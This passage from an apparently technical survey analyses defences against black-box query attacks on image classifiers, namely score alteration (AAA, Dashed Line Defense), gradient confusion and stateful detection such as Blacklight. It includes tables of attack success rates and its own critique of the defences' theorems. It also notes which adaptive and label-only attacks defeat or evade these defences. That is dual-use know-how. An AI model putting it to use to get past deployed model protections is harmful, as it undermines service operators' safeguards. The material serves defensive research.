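A true margin of 5 becomes 1, and a true margin of 4 becomes 2, so an attacker who lowers the margin from 5 to 4 sees it rise and discards a useful change. The reported margin moves in the right direction only when the true margin crosses into another interval. For example, a drop from 6.1 to 5.9 appears as a drop from 11.9 to 0.1. A positive margin always stays positive, so the predicted label does not change. AAA also adjusts the model's confidence to match how often it is right, so ordinary users may get more useful scores.

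The Square Attack cut the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 trained on ImageNet from 77.1% to 9.3% in 2,500 queries, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. Accuracy under attack was 62.5% with AAA, 51.1% with adversarial training and 50.5% with random input noise.

Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence, but allowed them only 100 queries. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the linear version fell from 81.4% under the ordinary attack to 57.3% under an informed one. A second version replaces the reflected intervals with a smooth sine curve, which misleads the attacker over only part of each interval. Its accuracy fell less, from 78.3% to 76.4%, and Chen and colleagues concluded that it could resist informed attackers.

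Fu and colleagues repeated the test with 2,500 queries on ImageNet and reached a different conclusion. They ran the ordinary Square Attack and three versions adapted to altered scores on 1,000 images that the undefended model classified correctly. The table gives the results for WideResNet-50 with an l-infinity limit of 0.05.

| Defence | Accuracy under the ordinary attack | Lowest accuracy under any of the four attacks |
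|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, linear | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, sine | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 60.9% |

The linear version of AAA gave the best protection of any defence against the ordinary attack but the worst against informed attackers. Ranked by lowest accuracy, the defences came in the same order on the two other networks tested. None of the four attacks averaged the answers to repeated queries, so the test probably overstates how well input noise protects a model. Noise stopped far fewer Square Attacks in the tests by Qin and colleagues, where attackers could average and had 10,000 queries, though those tests used a different network.

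Fu and colleagues' Dashed Line Defense also divides the margin into intervals. Within each interval, the reported margin switches between a rising line and a falling line over many narrow bands. A decrease between two reported margins may therefore mean that the attacker has moved closer to success or further from it.

Fu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the ordinary attack's success probability that holds even with unlimited queries. They analyse a version of the defence that picks the rising line at random with probability p, and assume that the true margin starts at or above the interval length τ and changes by at most ε per step. The success probability is then at most p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋. With τ = 6, ε = 0.5 and p = 0.5, this is about 1 in 2,000, but in the experiment the ordinary attack succeeded against this version on 29.8% of images. One of the assumptions must often fail, probably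 because the attack's stripes and large squares can change the margin a lot in one query.

Altering scores in these ways does not affect label-only attacks, as Chen and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both acknowledge. Chen and colleagues consider them a smaller threat because they typically need thousands of queries, while score-based attacks may need only dozens. Even so, RayS can change the label of most ImageNet images within 5,000 queries, so label-only attacks remain a threat to models defended only by altering scores.

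### Gradient confusion

AAA reverses the slope of the margin regardless of how the scores depend on the image. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* describes a defence that uses this dependence to choose a misleading direction.

Let J be the matrix that converts a gradient with respect to the model's raw class scores into a gradient with respect to the image. If a is the gradient of the true loss with respect to the raw scores, the gradient for the image is Ja. If b is the corresponding gradient of the reported loss, the attacker estimates roughly Jb. Their inner product is

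⟨Ja, Jb⟩ = ⟨JᵀJa, b⟩

For a given length of b, this is most negative when b points along −JᵀJa. The defence computes this direction, then searches for class probabilities that bring b as close to it as possible. It aims to keep the total change in the probabilities below 0.5 and restores the original top class if the search has changed it.

The calculation assumes that J stays the same after the probabilities change, which is only approximately true. The total change also exceeds the defence's own limit, averaging 0.58 on 1,000 ImageNet images, presumably because the defence rescales the probabilities after the search.

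The deployed defence always gives the same answer to the same image. Only the theoretical analysis uses randomness, by supposing that each query returns the true loss f with probability p and the altered loss f̃ otherwise. The attacker's gradient estimate then averages

p∇f_h + (1 − p)∇f̃_h

where the subscript h denotes Gaussian smoothing. The estimate is therefore biased towards the gradient of the altered loss. Its mean squared length, which determines how much it can vary, is at most

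(d + 4)²·(pG² + (1 − p)G̃²) + 2p(1 − p)ε²d/h²

Here G and G̃ are the steepest slopes of the two losses, and ε is the largest difference between their values. The last term arises when the attacker subtracts a true value from an altered one, or the reverse. In the deployed defence p is zero, so this term vanishes and only the bias remains, which averaging repeated queries does not remove.

The convergence theorem bounds a weighted sum of two averages over T steps: the average of ‖∇f_h‖², with weight p, and the average inner product of ∇f_h and ∇f̃_h, with weight 1 − p. The sum is at most a constant divided by √T. If the inner product is negative, the bound allows ‖∇f_h‖ to stay large for longer. The paper argues that letting p approach zero can make the bound on the true gradient arbitrarily large and so stop the attacker. But a very large upper bound does not prove that an attack is slow.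 At p = 0, the theorem no longer bounds the true gradient.

The measured angles do not support the premise of a negative inner product either, since that would require an angle above 90 degrees. Over 100 steps of the Square Attack on CIFAR-10, the average angle between the true gradient and the exposed one stayed at about 25 to 28 degrees. At 28 degrees, the cosine between them is still 0.88, far higher than an attacker could get by estimating the gradient from a few thousand queries.

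These angles may not match what attackers experience. The same measurement gives an average angle of only 8 to 10 degrees for AAA's sine version. But with Chen and colleagues' settings, the sine curve slopes the wrong way over about 43% of each interval, and there the angle should be close to 180 degrees. The discrepancy may arise because the measurement uses the same fixed-J approximation as the defence.

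A second theorem does give a lower bound on the probability that a search attack makes the wrong decision. For very small Gaussian steps, this probability is at least θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two gradients, or 28% at 50 degrees. For longer steps, the theorem subtracts a correction proportional to hd. If both gradients change by their own length over a distance of 1, the correction cancels the 28% bound on ResNet-50 once h exceeds about two millionths. The Square Attack changes pixel values by up to 0.1 at a time, so the theorem does not explain how well the defence works against it.

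The defence works well in experiments. The table shows success rates with a 1,000-query limit for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on ImageNet.

| Attack | ResNet-18, no defence | ResNet-18, AAA | ResNet-18, gradient confusion | ViT-B/16, AAA | ViT-B/16, gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, l-infinity | 98.0% | 38.1% | 28.1% | 22.3% | 21.9% |
| SignHunter, l-infinity | 99.0% | 32.1% | 14.5% | 15.1% | 21.4% |
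| Square, l-infinity | 99.4% | 43.4% | 30.7% | 26.7% | 33.8% |
| Square, l2 | 87.8% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 10.9% | 12.4% |

Gradient confusion beat AAA in every row on ResNet-18, but on the transformer it did worse than AAA against three of the four attacks. It did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and it added about 15% to the computing time.

The paper also tested two informed versions of the Square Attack on ViT-B/16, one that averaged repeated answers and one that looked for patterns in the defence. The more successful of the two reached 30.1% against gradient confusion and 40.5% against AAA. The ordinary attack reached 33.8% against gradient confusion, so neither informed version improved on it. Both exploit features of other defences, and an attack designed for gradient confusion might do better. The experiments included no label-only attacks, which the defence should not affect because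 it preserves the predicted label.

### Queries that resemble one another

A service can also look for attacks by comparing queries, because finite differences require the attacker to submit many almost identical images. With h = 0.001 on Inception v3, an NES probe lies about 0.5 from the current image in l2 distance. Two unrelated photographs whose pixel values differ by 0.3 on average lie at least 155 apart. If the service stores pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, about 95% of the values in a probe round back to those of the current image.

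Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed a detector based on this similarity in 2019. The service uses a neural network to turn each query into a short code, so that similar images have similar codes. It stores the codes for each account. For each new query, the service computes the average distance from its code to the nearest stored codes, and flags the account if that distance is below a threshold. Researchers call this stateful detection because each decision depends on earlier queries.

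Blacklight, which Huiying Li and colleagues published in 2022, compares queries using fingerprints instead of a neural network. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, computes a hash (a short code that changes completely if its input changes) for many overlapping segments, and keeps a small selection of the hashes. A small change to an image leaves many segments the same after rounding, so near-duplicates share many hashes. Blacklight flags a query that shares too many hashes with an earlier one. Li and colleagues reported that it detected all eight attacks they tested, often after a few queries.

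Detection can also catch label-only attacks, because Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump make many queries around one point on the boundary. It works well alongside random noise, since an attacker who averages answers has to submit exact duplicates. Its main drawback is memory use. Qin and colleagues object that a defender may have to store a long history and compare every new query with it. Later attacks have reportedly escaped such detection. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight had a 0% detection rate against their DPAttack.

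### Queries with unequal prices

Once a service reacts to suspicious queries, the total number of queries no longer measures what an attack costs. A flagged query may slow down the account, lead to its suspension or alert a human reviewer. A simple model gives each ordinary query a cost of 1 and each flagged query a cost of c, where c is greater than 1:

cost = ordinary queries + c × flagged queries

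Suppose a filter blocks prohibited images, and every blocked query counts as flagged. A score-based attacker starts from a blocked image and stops at the first one that gets through. If this takes 1,000 queries, 999 are flagged. Another attack might take 3,000 queries but have only 300 flagged. If each flagged query counts as c unflagged ones, the first attack has the lower weighted total when c = 1, but the second does once c exceeds about 3.9.

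Edoardo Debenedetti, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argued in 2023 for weighting queries unequally in this way. They found that existing label-only attacks make many flagged queries, and that attacks designed to make fewer flagged queries often need many more queries in total.

The k/d bound identifies the best gradient estimate for a given number of measurements, assuming that all measurements cost the same. When costs differ, the attacker wants the most progress for a given total cost, which may take more queries. Lower bounds on the number of queries are also lower bounds on cost if every query costs at least 1, but an attack that matches such a bound doesn't necessarily have the lowest cost.

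With stateful detection, the risk that a query exposes the attacker also depends on what the attacker has already submitted. That risk may be low for the first query near an image and high by the fiftieth. This makes a good surrogate model more valuable, because an attacker can compute its gradients without querying the target.

### The assumptions and the claims that need them

| Assumption | Claim that relies on it | Evidence that it can fail | Effect on label-only attacks |
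|---|---|---|---|
| The same image always gets the same answer | k exact measurements capture k/d of the gradient's squared length, and least squares is the best estimator | Input noise raised the bandit attack's failure rate on ResNet-50 from 2% to 53.6%, even with tuned settings | Labels near the boundary become unreliable |
| Reported scores follow the true loss | Finite differences approach the true gradient, and random search keeps only changes that help | AAA raised accuracy under the Square Attack from 9.3% to 62.5%, though informed attackers undid much of its protection in later tests | None, because the label stays the same |
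| The service judges each query on its own | An attacker can make as many similar queries as the budget allows | Blacklight detected all eight attacks in its designers' tests, though a later attack reportedly escaped it | Detection applies to them too |
| Every query costs the same | The attack with the lowest query count is the best | Flagged queries can lead to slower service or suspension, and attacks that reduce them often need more queries in total | Existing attacks make many flagged queries |
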